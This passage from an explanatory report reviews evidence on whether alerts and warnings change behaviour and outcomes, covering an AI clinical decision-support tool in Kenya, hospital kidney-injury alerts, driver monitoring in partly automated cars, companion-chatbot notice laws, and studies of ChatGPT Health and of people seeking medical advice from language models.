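Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in 28.4% of cases.

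An officer who orders two of three recommended tests may have dealt with the main danger, or may have left out the only test that mattered. Still, the experts' verdict suggests that officers often missed something important. The physicians in the Pakistan experiment had the opposite problem, doing worse after receiving wrong advice. A design that makes people more sceptical would have been a poor remedy at Penda, where the advice was usually sound.

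Officers had some good reasons to resist. In the survey for the 2025 study, one complained that the tool flagged injected medicines even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep anything down. Another wanted it to account for which drugs were available locally. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told reporters that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that they are seldom wrong. Her team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves ten or twelve minutes for each, including time spent on alerts.

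The researchers wanted to test the tool in routine conditions, so they did not add incentives for officers to follow its advice. Penda's push in March 2025 might have increased compliance. The pop-up could make officers look at a warning, but that was not enough to make them act on it.

### Why the Penda studies don't test the interface

Both studies compared officers who had AI Consult with officers who didn't. The results therefore combine the effects of GPT-4o's medical knowledge, the traffic-light display and, in 2025, the coaching. OpenAI attributes the 2025 results to all three but can't measure how much each contributed. The same model might have prevented just as many errors by listing possible problems in plain text at the end of the visit.

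Officers had to choose to consult the first version, and they did so in about 60% of visits. The next version ran the check automatically in every visit. The change suggests that the interface may matter, but Penda made other changes at the same time and did not randomise officers between the two versions. Penda could isolate the interface's effect by making red alerts mandatory for one randomly chosen group of officers and optional for another.

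The trial may also have underestimated the effect of the whole tool. It began at the same company four days after the 2025 study ended. If Penda assigned officers to groups afresh, some of those working without the tool had recently used it for eleven weeks and may have kept habits they learned from it.

### Kidney alerts in six American hospitals

Hospitals used pop-up alerts long before language models, and some trials of them have been large enough to measure deaths. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function, which is common in hospital and easy to miss because it causes no symptoms at first. The software detected it without AI, using a fixed rule based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The trial is still relevant to AI products because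 it tested whether to interrupt people with a warning, a choice their designers also face.

The trial included 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software checked every patient's record but displayed the alert for only half of them, chosen at random. For these patients, the alert popped up whenever a doctor or other clinician who could order treatment opened the record. It linked to suggested tests. Clinicians who agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis did not see the alert again for 48 hours. The creatinine results were in the record whether or not the alert appeared, so this trial came much closer to testing the display itself than either Penda study did.

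The alerts changed clinicians' behaviour a little. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without, and they recorded the kidney injury more often. But the patients did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of those with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or suffered worse kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

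At the two hospitals that did not train doctors, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. Wilson and colleagues divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. They describe the result as a reason for further research, not as proof of harm. It is still hard to dismiss, because the difference was large and the death rate without alerts matched the rate at the same hospitals before the trial. They found that extra fluids, the drugs patients received and the type of clinician who saw the alert did not explain the deaths. They suggest that alerts may distract clinicians from more important work or push them to act when waiting would be better.

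The ethics boards had let the researchers enrol patients without asking for consent, partly because everyone assumed, as designers of warnings often do, that a pop-up could do little harm.

### Do more specific recommendations help?

Wilson and colleagues noted that their alert reported a problem without recommending anything specific to the patient. The same group later tested a more targeted version in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023). This version appeared only for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that clinicians stopped significantly more of these drugs when they saw the alert, and that one subgroup of the more than 5,000 patients had better outcomes. This is encouraging,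 but a benefit in a single subgroup is weaker evidence than a benefit across the whole trial.

Advice written by experts has not reliably helped either. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* describes a trial at seven hospitals in which a specialist team sent recommendations for each patient through the electronic record. Pharmacy Times' *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) reports that clinicians followed only 33.8% of the recommendations and that kidney injuries progressed just as often as without them.

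The most recent trial used machine learning to identify hospital patients at risk of kidney injury before it occurred. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) randomised 180 such patients. For half of them, a high risk score led to a visit from a kidney specialist, who examined the patient and spoke to the care team within six hours. Kidney injury developed in 42% of this group and 36% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

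Clinicians fully followed only 41% of the early recommendations on drugs and fluids, even though the advice was given in person, compared with 68% of similar recommendations in ordinary consultations, Pharmacy Times reports. The researchers suspect that advice seems less urgent before any damage is visible. This is a problem for any system that predicts accidents, because warnings early enough to help are also the easiest to put off.

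Studies of kidney alerts, taken together, show better results than the best trials do. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury but not with fewer deaths. Much of the favourable evidence comes from weaker study designs. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials found less benefit and some signs of harm. Hospitals that introduce alerts often improve their kidney care in other ways at the same time, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those improvements from the effect of the alerts.

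### Alert fatigue and levels of severity

Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard even important alerts because there are so many. Penda encountered this problem during testing, when an early version of AI Consult showed a red pop-up for almost any gap in a patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but officers could not have dealt with them all, and Penda feared that officers would start to ignore red alerts altogether. At one point, acknowledging one alert set off a new check of unfinished notes, which produced another alert. Wilson and colleagues accounted for how many other alerts clinicians received and found that fatigue could not explain the deaths in their trial.

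Sorting alerts by severity is the usual remedy. For example, software that warns about dangerous drug combinations can block the worst ones, ask for a reason before allowing a risky one, and show a note that doesn't interrupt the doctor for the rest. Suppose a doctor gets 100 pop-ups a week, two of them about life-threatening combinations, and reads one in ten carefully. She will probably miss both. If the software shows her only the five most serious pop-ups, she is much more likely to read the two life-threatening ones.

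This works only if the software sorts the alerts correctly. At Penda, the colours matched the risk of diagnostic error fairly well. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For the choice of tests, however, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so officers could not take a green checkmark there as a sign that an error was less likely.

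A quieter alert is also easier to miss. Njeri once saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The tool showed an alert to check his heart because it was beating too fast. The alert was yellow, so she could have ignored it, but she checked and heard a murmur. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

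## Have attention warnings in partly automated cars reduced crashes?

There is good evidence that attention warnings in partly automated cars change what drivers do, but so far very little evidence about whether they prevent crashes. Millions of people now drive cars with these warnings, so if the warnings do prevent crashes, crash statistics should eventually show it.

The warnings come with partial automation, in which a car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. This is Level 2 on a scale from the standards body SAE International. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. By 2023, more than half of new vehicle lines offered such a system (Cicchino, 2024, *Convenience or safety system?*).

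Supervising a partly automated car is a demanding form of human oversight. A clinical officer at Penda could take a minute over a red alert, but a driver who looks up too late may have only a second or two to brake. The job is also dull, because the car gets nearly everything right. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites decades of research showing that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. Its publisher, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates serious transport accidents in the United States but cannot make rules.

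### How a car checks its driver

A driver monitoring system uses sensors to check whether the driver is attentive and alerts the driver if not. Many cars have relied on a sensor that detects the small turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. This method is crude because it may warn a driver who has both hands on the wheel but isn't turning it, and a driver who is reading a text message can silence the warning with a knee. Newer systems add a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head.

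Alerts usually escalate. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the sequence works like this:

1. After the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds, the car displays a message and usually sounds a chime.
2. If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel.
3. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

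Designers often start with a mild alert to avoid annoying or startling people (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). Some cars also lock drivers out of the system if they ignore the alerts for too long. Braking and lockouts go further than most interaction guidelines, because they take effect even if the driver ignores every message.

### The guidelines and the ratings

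The United States has no mandatory standard for driver monitoring. In 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's car safety regulator, published voluntary guidelines on distraction. They recommend that using a built-in screen take a driver's eyes off the road for no more than two seconds at a time, and that the total time for each task be limited. NHTSA wrote them for devices such as navigation screens, at a time when nearly all drivers did their own steering.

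Europe is stricter. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP, a European car-testing programme, has more detailed requirements for its top safety ratings. The 2022 Mach-E would not meet several of Euro NCAP's current requirements.

| | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
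| Repeated short looks away | Not added together | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a protocol for rating the safeguards in partly automated cars in March 2024. Its testers check how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat the monitoring. The Institute also wants automatic emergency braking to stay on whenever partial automation is in use.

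The Institute published its first ratings the same month. It rated none of the 14 systems good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Autopilot and BlueCruise were both rated poor, although NTSB writes that BlueCruise compared favourably with other makers' systems. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, also rates partial automation and sometimes disagrees with the Institute about the same vehicle. A good rating from either would mean that a car has the recommended safeguards, but it wouldn't show that its drivers crash less.

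### Tesla changes the warnings in two million cars

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes. Drivers had often met the car's attention checks before they crashed, but still failed to react to what was in front of them. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

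In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to strengthen the warnings and controls. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis and said it was acting to resolve the investigation, but it acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla sent the new software to the cars over the air. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 99% of them had the update by the end of 2025.

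NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes five changes:

- Attention messages became larger and moved higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.
- The car monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on.
- Attention checks became stricter as the car approached traffic controls away from highways.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week.
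- Drivers could choose a setting that switched off both steering and speed control if they overrode the steering by accident. The car would then slow noticeably, making it clear that they had to drive.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The agency had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery surface, and five happened after the driver accidentally overrode the steering while the speed control stayed on.

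Those 20 crashes do not show that the new warnings failed. Two million cars travel so far in four months that 20 crashes could still have happened even if the update had prevented half of all Autopilot crashes. Better attention warnings would probably do little to prevent crashes in which a car skids on a wet road. To work out crash rates, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with Autopilot on, with and without the update. It also asked how many warnings the cars had displayed and whether Tesla had estimated how many crashes each change would prevent.

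Tests gave NHTSA a more direct reason for concern. Staff at its research centre compared the warnings before and after the update and found no difference in when they began. But the test was preliminary and the cabin camera was covered, so it is weak evidence of how the update works when the camera can see the driver. NHTSA also objected that the setting for accidental steering overrides was off by default in cars that received the update. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and they could switch it off again while driving.

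More than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome. Without Tesla's mileage figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the recall reduced crashes per mile.

### Drivers learn how long they can look away

Researchers have had more success studying how drivers respond to the warnings. Mueller and colleagues analysed video of 14 people new to partial automation who each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The cars' software dated from 2021 and 2022, before the recall, and monitored attention only through the steering wheel.

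Autopilot's first alert was a silent message with a flashing blue light, which could last about 15 seconds. If the driver didn't respond, the car beeped once, then twice, and finally sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers received 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. They ended 98% of the alerts at the silent stage. In about half of the silent alerts where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, but the sensor had not registered it.

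| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

As the weeks passed, the video showed drivers spending more time looking away from the road and doing other things. Silent alerts became 26% more frequent, while escalated alerts fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became annoying, and that nudging the wheel would give them more time. A company that tracked only escalated alerts might wrongly conclude that its warnings were making drivers more attentive.

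Mueller and colleagues suggest that if people can learn a system's limits so quickly, stricter limits might teach them safer habits. The fall in lockouts fits this idea, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall may mostly reflect a change in that driver's behavior.

The Institute also followed 29 Volvo drivers and found that they multitasked more with partial automation than without it. Better automation may make this worse. The NTSB cites research in which drivers multitasked considerably more with a manufacturer's later systems, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its earlier ones.

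Drivers may also misunderstand what their cars can do. In a survey of owners of three makes, also cited by NTSB, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable doing this also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

The way a car steers can affect attention even without a warning. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections, and they let the car drift a little within its lane. According to research NTSB cites, drivers stay more engaged with this shared steering, partly because they can feel that the car's steering is imperfect. This benefit only applies to systems that require hands on the wheel. Still, NTSB prefers designing systems that keep drivers involved to relying on warnings not to disengage.

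### Crash rates with and without partial automation

Looking away makes a crash more likely, but time spent looking away is still only a surrogate for crashes. Cicchino, who works at the Institute, studied crashes directly, using police reports from 17 states and odometer readings to compare crash rates per mile for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017.

Some of the cars had partial automation as well as features that step in briefly to prevent a crash, such as automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention. Others had only those crash-prevention features. The table shows how much lower the crash rate was for cars with partial automation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

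| Type of crash | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car in front | 26% lower (45% lower to no difference) | 43% lower (59% to 20% lower) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 25% lower (44% lower to no difference) | 31% lower (49% to 7% lower) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The highway figures alone suggest that Nissan's system prevented about a quarter of these crashes. But the Nissans with partial automation also had fewer crashes on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system. Its steering support doesn't work below 37 mph unless the car is following another vehicle. The system couldn't have prevented crashes while it was switched off, so the cars or their drivers probably differed in some other way.

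Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the difference in lane-departure crashes was larger in the dark. Partial automation was also optional, and the people who bought it may have been more careful drivers. They may also have driven more of their miles on highways, which would lower their crash rate per mile on slow roads. Cicchino concluded that people should think of partial automation as a convenience and that there is no convincing evidence that it prevents crashes.

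The same data did show a clear benefit from automatic emergency braking. On highways, Rogues with a collision warning and automatic braking hit the car in front about half as often as Rogues with neither. Unlike an attention warning, automatic braking can work even if the driver does nothing.

The study was limited because the systems were early designs and Cicchino did not know how often drivers had used them. In data she cites on General Motors cars, owners of 28% of the vehicles with partial automation had never used it. The potential benefit is also small, because only about 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were of the relevant types and happened on interstate highways.

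Like the Penda trials, the study couldn't isolate the effect of the warnings because they came as part of the whole system. Steadier steering may have prevented some crashes while distraction caused others, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Two fatal crashes in Fords

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise in its hands-free mode crashed into stationary cars within eight days of each other. The first crash, on a highway in San Antonio, killed the driver of a Honda. The second, in a Philadelphia work zone, killed two people. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked before impact.

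The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's screen for directions to a charging station. He was travelling at about 75 mph, and the road gave him a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. According to NTSB's analysis, he spent the last five seconds as follows:

| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
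| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second, though elsewhere the NTSB puts it at no more than 0.4 seconds. Yet the monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It issued an alert only after a driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, and each brief look at the road reset the timer.

Under this rule, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back at the road for 0.2 would never trigger an alert, despite having their eyes off the road 96% of the time.

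A stricter timer based on the 2013 guidelines would not have helped in those last five seconds either, because none of the driver's looks at the screen lasted two seconds. The two-second limit is meant to ensure that drivers see hazards in time, and it works reasonably well if they look at the road properly between glances at a screen. But a look at the road lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds is too short to notice that a car ahead is not moving, so a driver can stay within the limit without seeing the danger.

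The car had alerted the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash for looking away too long. At the second alert, he was still almost 900 feet from the Honda and had time to avoid it. The alerts did not escalate, so he probably looked up and then went back to the screen. The warnings may have worked as Ford designed them, but they did not keep his attention on the road.

A system that followed Euro NCAP's rules might have worked better. The rules set a limit of 10 seconds looking away in 30, and NTSB estimates that he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds in roughly the last half-minute. None of his looks at the road in the last five seconds was long enough to reset the count. The system could therefore have warned him about the pattern, though he might have gone back to the screen after that warning too.

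The monitoring system recorded that the driver was looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, but a camera image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators asked another person to look at a phone in that position in the same model of car. The system consistently recorded that he was looking at the road, because it measured the direction of his eyes but could not detect that a phone was in the way.

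Better phone detection might not have prevented this crash. The driver had been drinking, had cannabis in her blood and was going about 27 mph over the limit. Ford's monitoring system was not designed to detect impairment. Drivers using BlueCruise also did not have to turn on the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, and even with it on, they could set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

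Ford told investigators that it did not expect any maker's current braking system to reliably recognise a stationary vehicle at such speeds in the dark. It had also programmed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. At those speeds, sensors are more likely to mistake signs or bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason could endanger the traffic behind.

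This was a reasonable concern, but it left the driver solely responsible for responding to a common and deadly hazard. The owner's manual contained general warnings about the cruise control but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. A clearer manual would have been more transparent, though it might not have prevented either crash. The San Antonio driver had driven his car almost 12,000 miles, and the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in any of the partial automation crashes it had investigated.

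The NTSB credited Ford for using a camera and restricting hands-free driving to suitable highways. It recommended that Ford's new cars detect repeated short glances and phones in the driver's line of sight, and that emergency braking stay on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

Stronger automatic braking could save more lives than better alerts. From September 2029, most new cars in the United States must be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and must begin braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if the Ford in San Antonio had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74 mph. This would have reduced the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

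### Crashes that makers don't hear about

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule applies when someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or the crash involves a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. Since June 2025, carmakers have had five days to report a crash after learning of it.

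But carmakers do not always learn of these crashes. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when the NTSB asked for details. Ford's cars sent some driving data to the company, but the data did not show whether an airbag had inflated.

Tesla reported 2,439 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total from all makers. Ford reported 35. These counts do not show that Tesla's Autopilot is more dangerous than Ford's BlueCruise, because they don't account for how far people drive with each system or how many crashes each maker hears about. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported incidents from data its cars had sent, so it is likely to hear about many crashes that another maker would miss.

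Even when makers report a crash, the records may not show whether the car had warned the driver. American rules do not require crash recorders to store alerts, or even to record whether partial automation was on. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded detailed BlueCruise data saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but its hazard lights were flashing afterwards. Without Ford's help, NTSB could not have established that either car was using BlueCruise.

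Since 2022, the European Union has required recorders in new models to capture the status of safety systems. NTSB first asked for data on automated driving systems in 2017, but in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider a rule requiring it. NTSB's latest recommendations would require cars to record driver alerts and to notify the maker of any crash that the maker must report.

The public may also not see everything that a maker does report. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a 2024 Model Y that left a highway in Missouri. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged, but the public version of its filing is redacted. To judge the warnings from crashes like this one, researchers would need to know whether the car had alerted the driver, and how long before the crash. They would also need to know how often the same alerts make drivers look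 up in time, because crashes that warnings prevent don't appear in NHTSA's database.

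## Do notices and warnings reduce misuse of chatbots and other consumer AI?

Most notices on consumer chatbots work only if the user reads and follows them, whereas a Ford can brake by itself if its driver ignores every alert. Some notices are meant to protect users from harming themselves, for instance by trusting a chatbot with a medical decision or depending on it for company, and these can appeal to the user's own interests. Others are meant to deter people who want to harm someone else, so they have to persuade those people to give up something they came for.

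### What the companion-chatbot laws require

Companion chatbots are AI systems that people use as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. New York and California both began regulating them by requiring notices. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Legislature, 2025) requires operators to tell users of all ages that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 telephone line.

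California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and is narrower. Operators must give adults a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. They must always give one to users they know are minors, and remind those users every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the bill required the three-hour reminder for everyone. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments limited it to known minors, and the bill lost some support because of these and other changes.

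In September 2026, California replaced its rules for minors with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). The law's text, posted on GovBuddy as *SB 1119* (2026), adds time limits that only a parent can change.

| | New York, since November 2025 | California, since January 2026 | California, from July 2027 |
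|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Every user | Known minors, and anyone likely to be misled | Children, and anyone likely to be misled |
| Repeated notice | Every three hours | Every three hours, for known minors | "Periodically", for children |
| Default time limit | None | None | For children, one hour per session and two hours per day |
| Response to suicidal thoughts | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service | Referral, plus an alert to a parent or a direct link to a crisis line if a child is in imminent danger |

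According to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, California's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July. Since it repeals the old rules for minors, operators would apparently have no state duty to show minors a break reminder for those six months.

The time limits could have more effect than the reminders did. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes at a time, six times a day, would never see a three-hour reminder, but would reach the two-hour daily limit at the end of the third session. The limit also works on someone who ignores every message, as a lockout does in a car. But it covers only one operator's chatbots, so the teenager could switch to another company's.

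New York has also moved beyond notices. In October 2026 it banned 12 kinds of "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s, effective 1 January 2027. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* lists pretending to be human as one of them. Developers must therefore prevent the false impression that the chatbot is human, instead of correcting it with a notice every three hours.

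None of this shows that the break reminders had failed. California replaced them after less than nine months, and operators' first annual reports under the 2025 law aren't due until July 2027. Those reports will cover crisis referrals, not the effects of the reminders.

Adam's Law does introduce one useful test. From 2028, operators must check every two years, with representative samples of children and parents, that people can find and use the safety features. This would show whether people miss a notice, as they missed the word "might" in Microsoft's failed survey experiment, but not whether children who noticed a reminder took a break or whether the break helped.

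### Could reminders hurt lonely users?

In a February 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study media and health, disputed that reminding people they are talking to a machine will make them less attached to it. This is the usual argument for reminders, but Laestadius told The Independent that "the evidence does not currently support this idea".

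Campos-Castillo argues that many people confide in chatbots because they are not human. A teenager may tell a chatbot something she would never tell a classmate, since the chatbot won't tease her or repeat it around school. If so, reminding her that the chatbot isn't human only repeats what made her comfortable. WUWM (2026) reports a related concern, that reminders may encourage intimate disclosures without the legal protection that covers a conversation with a doctor or a lawyer.

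Reminders might also cause distress. Some users already feel sad that their companion isn't human, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder that the companion doesn't exist in this world could lead a user to consider suicide. Campos-Castillo notes that a young person who died by suicide had written in a final message of wanting to join a chatbot. That message is a serious reason to study the risk, but it doesn't show that a reminder prompted the wish or that reminders make such wishes more common.

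An earlier opinion article in Undark (2025) takes the opposite position from the commentary and recommends frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations instead of a single disclosure at the start. It also recommends that chatbots stop reinforcing delusions and direct users who show signs of despair, self-harm or psychosis to human support.

These positions may conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different users. A reminder might help correct someone's false belief that a chatbot is conscious and has a secret message for him. But a lonely person who already knows that her companion is software has no such belief to correct. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves expect reminders to be less risky during less emotional conversations. A reminder triggered by a three-hour timer appears regardless of what the user believes or how emotional the conversation is.

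Both articles rely on plausible mechanisms and individual cases, not on trials in which some users saw reminders and others did not. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the commentary calls for research into how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Meanwhile, lawmakers are requiring reminders whose effect is unknown. The trial of kidney alerts in American hospitals is a good reason not to assume that a message is harmless.

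The case for crisis referrals is different because they give the user something to do, such as calling a telephone number. But the operator first has to show the number to the people who need it.

### Crisis notices that appeared in the wrong cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. If a user describes thoughts of self-harm, it is supposed to show a banner with the 988 crisis line. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested whether it does. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes their study as the tool's first independent safety evaluation.

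The team wrote medical cases from 21 specialties, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies, and used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgently each patient needed care. It tested each case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026).

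TechBriefly (2026) reports that the crisis banner appeared more reliably when users mentioned no specific method of self-harm than when they described a concrete plan, which generally signals greater danger. Girish Nadkarni, a senior researcher on the study, said the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk".

Changing the banner's wording or colour could not fix this, because users can't respond to a banner that never appears. As with the Ford that could not detect a phone, the warning's effectiveness was limited by the system that triggered it.

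The finding also shows a problem with the figures California plans to collect. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts, including 1,000 who describe a plan.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to users without a plan | 8,100 of 9,000 | 6,300 of 9,000 |
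| Referrals to users with a plan | 300 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Total the operator would report | 8,400 | 7,250 |

In this invented example, Chatbot A would have a higher referral count than Chatbot B, even though it missed 700 of the people in most danger and Chatbot B missed 50. The totals also don't show whether anyone called the number. An operator could raise its count by showing the banner more readily, but users might then start to ignore it.

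The evaluation found a similar weakness in ordinary medical advice. Medical Economics reports that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of the cases that three physicians had judged to be emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in cases such as impending respiratory failure, it told patients to see a doctor within a day or two.

Nadkarni's team used written cases, so the 52% does not measure the share of real emergencies the tool misses. Real users may describe their symptoms in less detail than a researcher would, or ask a follow-up question that changes the advice. Some would go to hospital whatever a chatbot recommended. The test covered only the version available shortly after launch, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since then.

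### When people and chatbots work together

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found that a chatbot's medical knowledge often did not reach its users. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in 2024 and asked each to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written cases, such as a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered.

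The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three widely used language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models.

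| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without a model | Roughly 45% | About the same as people with a model |

The 45% is an estimate from the reported odds, which were 1.76 times as high for people without a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models seem to have made people worse at working out what might be wrong and no better at deciding what to do about it.

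The transcripts help show where the knowledge was lost. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full case, but about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants named one in about a third of their final answers.

The first drop occurred partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would normally ask about whatever the patient had left out, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

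The second drop occurred after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct. Participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct ones, as 38.7% of the conditions they listed in their final answers were correct. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

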